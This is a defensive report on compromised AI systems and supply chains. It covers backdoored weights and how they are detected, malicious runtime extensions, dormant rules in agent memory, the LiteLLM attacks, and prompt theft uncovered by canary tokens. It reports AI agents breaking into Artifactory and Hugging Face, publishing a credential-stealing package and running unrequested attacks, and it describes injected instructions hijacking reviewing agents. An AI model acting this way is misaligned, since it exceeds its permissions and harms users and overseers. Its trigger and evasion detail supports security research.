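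The researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for operating a computer by text commands. The altered model produced the attacker's chosen command in at least 98.8% of recorded test cases where the trigger appeared in the agent's working text, and in none of the more than 2,000 cases without it. Changing six neurons in the larger Qwen3.6-27B worked less reliably, with success rates of 51% when the researchers had few examples to work from and 84% when they had many. These figures measure what the model would write next in a recorded session, not how often a freely running agent would complete an attack. The damage a triggered agent can do depends mainly on what its user has permitted it to do.

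The altered Qwen models did nearly as well as the original on AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the original got 62% right on a first attempt and the two altered versions got 58% and 60%. On the 2026 problems, there was almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each altered version completed 37. A difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance when each model gets one attempt, and an owner who lacks the original's score has nothing to compare 37 with. Microsoft's claim that the altered model passes all evaluations is slightly overstated but reasonable in practice.

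The edit is detectable in the weights. When the trigger appears, a few neurons must override the rest of the model, and the weights that let them do so tend to differ in size or direction from those of neighbouring neurons.

Two other demonstrations from late 2026 tie the trigger to where the model runs. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes one by the security firm CertiK, in which the same weights and greeting opened the calculator on a Mac but produced a polite reply on an Nvidia server. The backdoor exploits a difference in how the two machines handle extremely small numbers. A model that passes a test on one kind of hardware may therefore still behave maliciously on another.

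Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained a model that behaves normally in plain chat but leaks a secret from its environment as soon as it has a tool for running commands. Vetting the model only in chat will therefore miss the problem. The model leaked the secret in all 20 trials in which its instructions prohibited this. File formats that block hidden programs offer no protection, because the file contains only weights.

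### Five ways to look for a hidden change

The easiest check is to compare the file's checksum, or hash, with the original's. This would reveal a Lazarus edit to a released model, but not poisoned training data. It also misses Weight2Shell, since both machines load the same file. Many people also run compressed, fine-tuned or merged versions of a model, whose hashes would not match the original's. A digital signature also proves who signed the file, but they may have signed a compromised model.

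An owner who has a trusted copy of the base model can compare its weights with those of the model they received. Lazarus changes a few weights by a lot, while fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, so Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison to anyone who hosts third-party models. It should work less well against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, as in Model-as-a-Trojan, because the comparison would show only that the model had been fine-tuned, which the supplier had already said. If the base model's own training data was poisoned, the owner has no clean copy to compare with.

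TrojAI, which began in 2020, focused on cases where the owner has only the finished model. Its teams developed two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has a reference set, but in large models the traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing, but it did best in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took significant work. Reese and colleagues give no overall detection or false-alarm rate in their executive summary, and a single figure would mean little because the results depended so heavily on the type of model.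 They conclude that large language models make the traditional methods obsolete because there are too many possible inputs to search.

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a way to shorten the search. They had noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner first prompts a model under 510 different settings to make it reproduce fragments of its training data, then picks out the strings that recur. It adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and the output differs from what the prompt alone would produce. The scanner then ranks the suspected triggers. It only has to test strings that the model has leaked, instead of all 10²² possible strings.

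Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a low false-positive rate for its scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters but gives no figure. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have, and that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one request to the next.

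Triggers that depend on a topic are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted trigger connected with Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one text related to the trigger. This tested the scanner's premise and not the whole scanner, but a method that relies on leaks can't do much when they are this rare.

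An attacker can also make a trigger less fuzzy by including near misses in the training data, which are conversations that look similar to the trigger but shouldn't set it off. Lamerton and Roger's medium-sized model misfired on 22% of such conversations when trained without near misses, and on 1.5% when trained with them. A careful attacker's model may therefore lack the fuzziness that shortens a tester's search.

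Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the auditor already knows which bad behaviour to worry about, and tried to work out from the model's internals what would trigger it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Inspecting a model's internal activity detects backdoors very well once the trigger is present. Simple classifiers called linear probes have reached an AUROC above 99% on deliberately backdoored models, meaning that they score a triggered input higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked without being trained on the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but they knew the triggers beforehand. They also found that the internal features that best reveal a trigger do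 not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching those features off may not disarm the backdoor. A probe detects a backdoor only as it activates, so the owner has to run the probe whenever the model runs. It is still unknown whether probes would work on models that an attacker has trained to evade them.

An owner can also have an AI agent inspect the model. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time and up to two hours to decide whether someone had tampered with it. The agents had no clean copy for comparison and no hint about where to look. The team also built a small automatic detector that scores five features of the weights, two of them based on how AI agents had approached the task.

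| Method | Tested on | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic weight detector | 35 Lazarus edits, 31 clean models | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra as auditor | 114 Lazarus edits, 103 clean models | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor | 114 Lazarus edits, 103 clean models | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Trigger scanner | 6 models that write insecure code | Most | No figure |
| Questioning, beneficiary unknown | Models with a narrow secret loyalty | 0% | 0% |
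| Questioning, beneficiary known | Models with a narrow secret loyalty | 0–17% | 0% |

One auditor, Astra, never classified an altered model as clean, but it reached no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models, so an owner could not rely on it to approve a clean one. The other, Opus 5.5, correctly cleared 96 clean models but also cleared 47 altered ones.

Microsoft wants automated inspection to become routine before anyone deploys a model. Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at the software company Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft's blog post offered "no operational detection rates, false-positive rates, or costs" to justify confidence in agent auditors at the scale of a large business. The research paper does report laboratory rates, but most of his objection still holds. All the altered models were variants of three base models with the same kind of edit, and the researchers trained the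 detector on some of these edits and tested it on others. Kirkwood also warned that catching experimental edits proves little about catching an attacker who designs around the scanner.

False alarms are also a problem. Suppose that one in 1,000 uploads to a model-sharing site carried a Lazarus edit. If the site scanned 1,000 uploads with the automatic detector, it would flag about 97 clean models and probably the altered one, and somebody would have to examine them all. That might be manageable for a company that vets a few models a year, but a site that receives thousands of uploads would need a much lower false-alarm rate. Scanning is still worth doing because it would catch a careless attacker, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that a model is unaltered.

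### Combining the defences

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four complementary approaches. Infrastructure security keeps tamperers out through access controls, logs that an intruder can't rewrite, and programmes against insider threats. Data auditing filters the training data and records where it came from. Model auditing tests the model's behaviour and inspects its weights. AI control assumes that the owner may never be certain about a model, so it monitors the model in use and blocks harmful actions. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will get the work funded.

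How much each defense helps depends on how the attacker gets in. Data auditing does nothing against Lazarus, where the most valuable protection is a strict limit on who can write to the weights. An attacker who puts 250 poisoned documents on the public web can get around that limit, because the developer collects the documents and trains the model on them. Only data auditing has a chance of stopping this attack before training begins.

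Backdoors are also hard to remove once detected. TrojAI's teams could weaken a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues describe removing one completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to a specialised training method that improved removal in the models tested, even when the defender did not know the trigger. An owner who uses it still cannot confirm that no backdoor remains.

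This is a good argument for AI control, which can work even when every inspection of the model has failed. The leak in Model-as-a-Trojan uses the look-ups that turn website names into network addresses, which many sandboxes allow. Haryati and Zychlinski could expose it by planting a canary token among the agent's secrets and logging the look-ups, and stop it by allowing look-ups only for approved names. None of these measures requires the owner to know that anything is wrong with the weights.

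## Tampering with the software and services around a model

Even a perfect inspection of the weights would miss an intruder who controls the software around them. That intruder might tamper with the runtime, the notes and instructions an agent keeps between sessions, or the packages that both depend on.

### A malicious add-on in the runtime

Runtimes have to work with chips from many manufacturers, so they accept extensions that outside developers write to make models run faster on particular hardware. An extension works directly on the numbers in the runtime's memory, because copying them somewhere safer first would take extra time. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a widely used open-source runtime, to find out what an attacker could do with this access. During training, the extension could read and alter the data, the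 weights and the gradients, which are the corrections that training applies to the weights. It could also read the settings of the run. It needed only an ordinary user's permissions and opened no network connections.

In one experiment, AiSpy strengthened a backdoor that was otherwise too weak to work. The researchers put a faint mark on a single poisoned training image. When AiSpy detected the mark, it fed the image back into training many times and multiplied its effect on the weights. The trigger then fooled the image classifier 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, compared with 0.3% without AiSpy. On the larger ImageNet, the rate rose from 0.1% to 93%. Filters that search training data for poisoned images caught most of them when they made up 2.5% of the data, but almost none at 0.5% or less.

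The published settings for AiSpy don't quite match the reported result. Rahaman and colleagues report repeating one image 200 times at five times the normal effect, and conclude that it had as much influence as 20% of the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so those settings give the image the weight of 1,000 images, or only 2%. The researchers may have repeated the image more often than they state. The test also used a small image classifier, and it is unclear how well the method would work on a language model.

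Another experiment did use language models, with up to 7 billion parameters. AiSpy stole the settings of the training run, such as the learning rate and batch size, which developers often keep secret because good ones can take weeks of computing to find. The settings fitted into 14 bits. AiSpy hid each bit in tiny changes to 1,024 weights, and an accomplice who knew the secret could read the bits from the released model, with no errors in 57 runs. Egress controls can't catch this, because the owner publishes the stolen information along with the model. The theft may be worth less than the paper suggests, because the researchers compared the stolen settings with random ones, and a competent rival would choose better ones.

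Five malware scanners did not detect AiSpy. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that public scanning rules don't yet cover attacks of this kind, so the misses are due more to the rules than to the scanners. A backdoor scanner for language models classified every altered model it checked as clean, and a monitor that tracked timing and activity in each layer did no better than chance. The backdoored image classifier had the same structure and file size as a clean one. A checksum would not help either, for the same reason it misses poisoned training data.

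The attack requires a developer to install the extension. The researchers installed it themselves, but a real attacker would have to pass it off as a useful speed-up or take over an existing extension. ONNX Runtime also gives extensions unusually wide access during training, while Nvidia's runtime, TensorRT, exposes much less to them.

### Dormant instructions in an agent's memory

Many agents reread their notes, plug-ins and standing instructions in later sessions. A malicious rule stored there can work much like a backdoor, and an attacker can plant it long after the model's release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls the worst case "Order 66", after the *Star Wars* command that activates implants in clone soldiers and turns them against their commanders. In this scenario, many agents carry the same dormant rule until an ordinary-looking email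 activates it, and they then delete everything their credentials can reach, including backups.

Six conditions have to hold for this to happen. Someone has planted the rule, the rule has survived, a trigger arrives, the agents have the authority to act, important files are within reach, and recovery fails. The attack also has to reach many agents at once, and the analysis sets out the ways it could do so:

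*(shared release and broadcast trigger) or (later planting and broadcast trigger) or (spread from agent to agent)*

Removing any one of the six conditions stops the attack, but an owner who can't guarantee removing one has to block every route. Scanning released models doesn't block the memory route, and filtering triggers out of incoming email doesn't stop agents from infecting one another. The conditions on authority and recovery are the most practical to remove, because doing so doesn't require anyone to recognise a malicious sentence. A separate program can block bulk deletions regardless of why an agent attempts them, and owners can store backups where the agents' credentials don't work.

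Spread between agents is easy to underestimate. In an example with invented numbers, each infected networked agent infects 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones, while each infected isolated agent infects 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. Within either group alone, the infection would die out because each case leads to fewer than one new case. But the groups keep reinfecting each other, so the number of cases grows by about 9% per generation.

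Most of the individual steps have worked in experiments. AgentPoison planted triggers in agents' memory and succeeded more than 80% of the time while poisoning less than 0.1% of the stored records. In AgentWorm, a single message made an agent write a malicious instruction into its own startup file, follow it after a restart and pass it on. The chain succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Written warnings to the agent reduced the success rate from 65% to 37% at best, while a sandbox that protected the startup file reduced it to zero.

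Attackers have used some of these steps too. A check of 98,380 public skills, which are plug-ins for agents, confirmed that 157 were malicious. In May 2026 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud infected about 323 JavaScript packages and changed the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code so that the malware ran again at the start of each session. In July 2025 an attacker came closest to the final, destructive step by inserting instructions to wipe files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, but a syntax error prevented them from running. The analysis found no public case of the full chain up to 5 August 2026, so Order 66 remains a hypothetical combination of steps that work separately.

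### A trusted name on an altered image

OpenAI's agents tampered with a package store on 9 July 2026, two days before they broke into Hugging Face. One agent had been assigned to attack a target machine in a security test. It tried to make the machine run an image it had built, which would have let it run any command there and pass the test. Agents uploaded the image to an outside account whose login details had leaked online. The agent then used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the store's software, to make the store fetch the image and file it under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises. After that, a machine that requested the trusted image could receive the agents' version.

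OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the altered image. That may have been luck, because the test system could have fetched and run the image automatically if it had created or restarted a target of that kind in the meantime.

A name offers no protection here, because the machine requests content by name and the store determines which content it receives. Anyone who controls the store, or can trick it as the agents did, therefore controls what the machine gets. Checking the name again on arrival doesn't help, because the name is correct even when the content has been replaced.

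A cryptographic digest is a checksum that is computed from the content itself and is practically impossible to forge. An image consists of layers of files and a manifest that lists each layer's digest, and the image's own digest is computed from the manifest. Changing one byte in a layer therefore changes that layer's digest, the manifest and the image's digest. A machine that requests an image by its digest can recompute the digest from what arrives and reject anything that doesn't match, so it no longer has to trust the store. With a common 256-bit digest, an attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts to make a different image that passes.

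The machine must get the digest from somewhere the attacker can't change. If it had fetched the trusted image's current digest from Artifactory, Artifactory could have returned the altered image's digest, and the check would have passed. OpenAI's published plan restricts or replaces services like Artifactory but doesn't mention digest checks.

### The two attacks on LiteLLM

The same weakness had already caused real damage in March. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to models from many providers, so it often holds the API keys for all of them. According to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP first changed the version labels of Trivy, a security scanner, to point to malicious code. LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and the tampered scanner stole the token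 that LiteLLM used to publish its releases.

On 24 March the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. A researcher alerted others after the malware severely disrupted his computer (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026). PyPI blocked the packages after about 45 minutes. Even so, investigators later linked data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

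LiteLLM then tightened its release process with signed images, fixed version labels and a single publishing account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. An attacker still got through on 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that the company had put in a public repository in May. The company noticed at the time and removed the file but didn't revoke the key, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

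The attacker used the key to reach an internal tool and took three engineers' access tokens from its logs. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records. The altered process took its source code from the repository Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen, and LiteLLM's own system signed the result.

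The malicious package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, Martin reports, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. On 30 November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed an undated LiteLLM attack among the events of recent weeks. This is almost certainly the same attack, as there is no sign of a separate one in November.

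### Agents that attack shared software

People carried out both LiteLLM attacks, as far as anyone has reported, but AI agents have started to attack shared software too. In one of the three incidents Anthropic found in its old transcripts, the test instructions mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. Claude Mythos 5 created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI. In the hour or so it was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The package stole credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, and the model used those credentials to get further in. Anyone who registers a missing package name controls what later users of that name receive, which is another reason not to rely on names.

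On 13 July, OpenAI's agents used a Ruby package to target OpenAI's own Artifactory, not the public RubyGems store. They got Artifactory to fetch the package, and a flaw in how it processed Ruby packages made it run their code before checking that the package was safe. This is how they first obtained Artifactory's signing key. The same day, they altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change that triggered its automated build system. Someone closed the proposal before it reached a release. Hugging Face's investigation found no tampering in the models, datasets or packages that the company distributes to the public.

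The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI models internet access in its tests but told them to attack only a simulated network. Twice, a model used real outside accounts or services anyway. An agent in AISI's tests also approached the maintainer of an open-source project, whose approval can put a change into every program that uses it. In AISI's fully simulated tests, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These rates apply to one test setup and can't be carried over to everyday use.

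Using agents to check outside code before anyone installs it can itself expose users to attack. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, asked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to review untrusted code for security flaws. Instructions hidden in the material got the agents to run malicious commands on the user's machine, despite the agents' existing safeguards.

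AI Now argues that developers cannot fix this in the model, because current models can't reliably separate instructions from the data they read, and it advises against using agents for cyber defence at all. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't establish how often it would succeed. The AgentWorm result suggests that protection outside the model can work even when the model is fooled. A reviewing agent could run on a disposable machine with no credentials and no way to reach other systems. That would contain the damage from malicious commands, but the hidden instructions could still cause the agent to report malicious code as safe, so its approval alone shouldn't be enough to admit a package.

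### What the remedies prove

| Remedy | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model or package | The holder of a certain key approved this exact file | An intruder may control the signing system, or the owner may have signed a compromised file |
| Pinned digest | The file is the one the user chose earlier | That file may already have been malicious, and security fixes wait until someone changes the digest |
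| Reproducible build | Anyone who builds the published source gets this same file | The source may be malicious, and somebody has to do the rebuilding |
| Attestation | A machine has loaded the stated software in the stated configuration | Approved software may still misbehave once it runs |
| Provenance for agent memory | Where each stored note or instruction came from | A trusted source can pass on malicious text |

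The October attack on LiteLLM is a good test of several of these defenses. Signing failed because the attacker controlled the signing system. Pinning protected anyone who had pinned an earlier version, since those were all clean. Reproducible builds could have exposed the attack, because the release's official source code didn't contain the malware and an independent rebuild would have produced a different file. But someone would have had to do the rebuild within two hours or, better, before the release went out.

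The build records also listed the lookalike repository as the source. An automatic check against the genuine repository's name would have blocked the release, or at least stopped users' systems from installing it. Provenance records are only useful if a person or program compares them with what the user expects.

These remedies help less against AiSpy. They make it harder to add an unknown extension to a runtime unnoticed, and attestation could reveal one that the owner hadn't approved. But an extension the owner has approved passes all the checks and can still alter the weights. Reproducible builds also can't be used to verify the running model, because the runtime rearranges the model's calculations for each combination of hardware and software version, so there is no standard result to compare it with.

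Rahaman and colleagues suggest switching off unused extension points, limiting what each extension may read and change, and repeating a sample of training steps on an independent system. Repeating steps is probably the most promising idea, since it checks what the extension did instead of who wrote it. But different hardware gives slightly different numbers even when nothing is wrong, and a careful attacker could make changes small enough to pass for those differences.

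A record of where each entry in an agent's memory came from would let the owner delete everything that arrived through a particular email account, for example. The record wouldn't show which entries are malicious, so the Order 66 analysis combines it with restrictions on what may write to memory and a new permission check before each consequential action.

There is little evidence on how widely people use these remedies, but LiteLLM's downloads allow a rough estimate for pinning. The security firm Socket counted about 23 million downloads of the library a week, which at an even rate would be about 240,000 in the time the malicious package was on PyPI. Wiz counted 49,000 downloads of that package, so perhaps four-fifths of the downloads in that time were of other versions, presumably because many projects had pinned a version number. However, traffic varies by the hour, and pinning a version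 number gives weaker protection than pinning a digest.

At least some popular projects, including LiteLLM, sign their releases. Reproducible builds are well established for ordinary compiled programs but not for the calculations a runtime assembles. Protection for agents' memory and instructions seems to be the least developed. The AgentWorm researchers examined 82 public configurations of OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, and none had enabled the sandbox that stopped their attack. None of 393 shared templates for agents' personalities prevented other agents from requesting changes to the core settings.

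## Detecting intrusions, and what a lack of alerts proves

Anyone who installed the malicious LiteLLM release in October got a correctly signed package from the usual source. After that, the only possible signs of the problem were the files the package opened, the connections it made and the later use of whatever it stole. System owners watch for such signs with sensors, a loose term for anything that records activity on a system and can raise an alert. How far owners can trust a lack of alerts depends on what their sensors can record.

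### What each kind of sensor records

Network sensors record which machines communicate, when, and how much they send. They are good at catching scanning, in which one machine tries to connect to many others in turn, and scanning by OpenAI's agents set off the alert of 27 June. They are much worse at catching an intruder who sends everything through a service that is allowed to make connections. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the company's package store, a machine whose job was to fetch outside files. At Hugging Face, the agents used a public dataset on the company's own platform to send commands to the servers they had taken over, so the traffic consisted of Hugging Face servers reading a Hugging Face dataset. But each server checked for new commands every five seconds, and a sensor that looks for regular repetition could detect that without reading the content.

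Identity logs record which account signed in, what it requested and what permissions it received. They can expose a stolen credential if the thief uses it in ways the owner never did. OpenAI received such an alert on 19 July, when accounts belonging to the package store were making unusual requests. Six days earlier, agents had forged an administrator credential with the store's real signing key and used it to list the store's users, groups and permissions. A credential signed with the real key passes every check, so someone who reviewed only failed logins would have found nothing.

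Logs sometimes omit the evidence needed to tell what an intruder did. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes how criminals used stolen credentials to run chatbots on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, at other people's expense. The security firm Permiso investigated several of these cases and found that none of the victims had turned on full logging. Amazon's default records left out the prompts and replies, so the victims could not tell what the intruders had done with the models. Other misuse looks like normal use. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) points out that someone who builds an imitation of a model by asking it enormous numbers of questions is using the service exactly as designed.

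Host sensors run on the machine itself and record which programs start, which files they open and what permissions they gain. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports on decoy AI servers that the security company left open to attack. In one pattern, the attackers fetched their malicious program from a public text-sharing site, which kept it out of the application's logs. The host records still showed the chain of programs that ended in a cryptocurrency miner. They did not show the prompt that had started the chain, so Wiz had to reconstruct a likely one.

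An intruder with full control of a machine can often switch off its host sensor. Even a working sensor may detect nothing at first. On 11 July, the agents obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, but the first confirmed command of their own ran there at 16:07. In the eleven and a half hours between, they uploaded specially made datasets, and the server's normal software disclosed the secrets when it opened them. A sensor that looked only for unfamiliar programs would have missed this activity.

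Decoys can reveal intruders because nobody has an honest reason to touch them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small fleet of honeypots (decoy machines) with files that appear to hold cloud credentials. The credentials are canary tokens, which trigger an alert when a thief tries one at Amazon. The honeypot also records the thief's network address and what else they did there. NVIDIA describes placing canaries inside model files, so that the decoy is stolen along with the model. These files use the Pickle format, which can run code when someone loads the file. The same property makes Pickle files dangerous to open, so many developers have moved to safer formats. A thief who loads the file on a machine without internet access would trigger no alert.

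Decoys can also reveal intruders very quickly. After its investigation, Permiso deliberately published a key to its own Amazon account. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes but did not use it heavily until about 40 days later, when they ran more than 75,000 prompts in two days. An alert triggered by any use of the key would have come almost immediately, more than a month before one triggered by an unusually large bill.

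Developers can also have software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, as OpenAI now does more widely.

### Dragos and the two million prompts

Customers of AI services usually have none of these sensors where their prompts end up. A prompt may pass through a router, which picks a provider, and sometimes through a reseller, before it reaches a machine that runs the model. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the Dragos experiment, in which about two million prompts carried canary tokens to such services.

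The fake secrets included web links, passwords and keys to Amazon cloud accounts. The keys were real, but the accounts behind them were empty and logged everything. Dragos sent each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so when someone used a key, it could look up the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos also mapped the routes the requests took. Every request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, which revealed any system that fetched it, and slightly faulty requests produced error messages that exposed the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify.

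Attackers used secrets that Dragos had sent to three hosting providers. None of the three knew about the theft until Dragos told them, although the earliest case dated from the middle of July. In the largest case, the attackers took a couple of hundred Amazon keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. They took every request from those windows. They tested some keys within hours, searched for stored files and more secrets, and tried to keep their access by adding users of their own. The keys were used for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon.

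The same intruder probably broke into two of the providers, because someone used secrets from both together, from a single rented server. On 1 November this intruder also started using ARTEX, the tool used to break into WorkOS a week earlier, though someone else could have used it there.

If someone uses a key from a prompt, that proves somebody read the prompt, but not that an outsider broke in. Dragos found that some other leaks came from resellers on an open marketplace who had offered models at the lowest price and logged and kept the requests. In one case, a person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand. Moore identified the leaking resellers by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watching which routes led to someone using the secrets in them.

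A dishonest employee at a provider is harder to rule out from outside. One employee is unlikely to have had access to prompts at two companies, but this argument doesn't cover the third company. A leak at Dragos itself would also have given strangers the secrets, but it should have exposed secrets from many providers and dates, and the largest theft was confined to one provider and a few short periods. OpenRouter, a popular router, says the tests showed no breach of its own systems.

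Moore thinks the attacker in the October theft copied requests as they arrived, because the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. Nobody has confirmed this. If the intruders at the other two providers did the same, that would explain how they obtained requests marked Zero Data Retention. Under that setting, the provider promises not to store the prompt, but this doesn't stop an intruder from copying it on arrival.

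Opened links are weaker evidence than used keys, because software opens links for innocent reasons, such as checking them for malware. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked as private. The lab could have opened most of these links without keeping anything.

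One link is harder to dismiss. It turned up in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it was working from a stored copy, even if the people in the chat were only looking into Dragos's complaint.

*Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* cannot establish how common such theft is, and notes that it does not show that all providers disclose their customers' conversations. The couple of hundred keys in the largest case were about one in 10,000 of the prompts, but the rate within the October windows was 100%, so the average is a poor guide to anyone's actual risk.

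The fake keys also trigger an alert only when someone uses them, not when someone reads the requests containing them. A thief who wanted business plans or medical details and ignored the keys would not have set off an alert. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the planted ones. That inference is sensible, but fake keys can't measure how many real requests the attackers copied.

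Dragos has not named the three providers, which makes its findings hard to check. OpenRouter removed three providers from its platform and took 125 endpoints, the addresses it sends requests to, off its Zero Data Retention list, some of them only as a precaution. It did not name the providers it removed either, and they may not be the same three. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* mentions that the AI hosting companies Phala, Together AI and Novita have published disclosures, but does not link them to the removals.

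### How Hugging Face reconstructed the July break-in

Unlike Dragos's three providers, Hugging Face noticed its intruder without outside help. It used AI-assisted detection and locked out the remaining agents two days after the first theft. That is fast by the usual standards of dwell time but slow compared with how quickly the agents worked. By then, the agents had connected an outside machine to the company's private network and created containers (packaged programs) with unusually wide powers. Both actions should be rare enough to justify an alert.

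Hugging Face then reconstructed what the intruder had done, a sequence of some 17,600 actions. If these all fell within the two days of the break-in, the agents acted about once every ten seconds. An analyst who spent one minute on each action would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, so it made sense to give the job to a language model.

The hosted models that Hugging Face tried refused to process the evidence, an awkward side effect of safeguards against hacking. Evidence of an intrusion is full of attack commands and stolen secrets, and a filter that checks only the text can't easily tell a responder from an attacker. OpenAI, for example, screens customers' requests to keep potentially dangerous hacking tasks from reaching its models. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, whose use nobody else could block.

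Another advantage of an open-weight model is that a company can run it on its own machines. Evidence from a break-in often contains credentials that still work, and the Dragos study gives a good reason not to send those to an outside service. But running a capable model takes hardware and practice, which are hard to arrange during an incident. Investigators also need to check the results against the raw logs, since METR found errors in the work of the AI agents it used on the same incident. And the reconstruction can't include actions that left no record.

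### How much silence is worth

A lack of alerts can make compromise less likely without ruling it out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an owner estimates a 10% chance that a system is compromised, and has a detector that catches 60% of compromises and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean systems. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are compromised, and the detector misses 40 of them. It also raises no alert on 855 of the 900 clean systems. So 40 of the 895 systems without alerts are compromised, or about 4.5%.

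In general, if *p* is the chance of compromise beforehand, *s* the share of compromises that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that remains after silence is:

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

In this example, the lack of alerts cuts the estimated risk of compromise by a little more than half, which is useful but far from proof. The result depends heavily on *s*, which varies with the kind of compromise. A network sensor has almost no chance of detecting a backdoor in a model's weights, so a lack of alerts from it barely changes the estimated risk of one.

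Most owners don't know their own value of *s*. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) covers a SANS Institute survey of organisations that run industrial control systems. Only 18% were very confident that their security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, and another 55% were somewhat confident. The survey also found that 58% reported seeing malware designed to evade detection over the past year. That figure includes only malware that somebody noticed, so it is weak evidence of how much got through.

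The direct way to estimate *s* is to stage intrusions and count how many the sensors catch. OpenAI is adding automated probes that do something like this. The estimate will probably be too high, because testers can only stage attacks they have thought of.

A second detector helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the owner adds one with the same 60% and 5% rates, working from a separate record. Both miss a compromise only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and if neither raises an alert, the remaining risk is about 1.9%.

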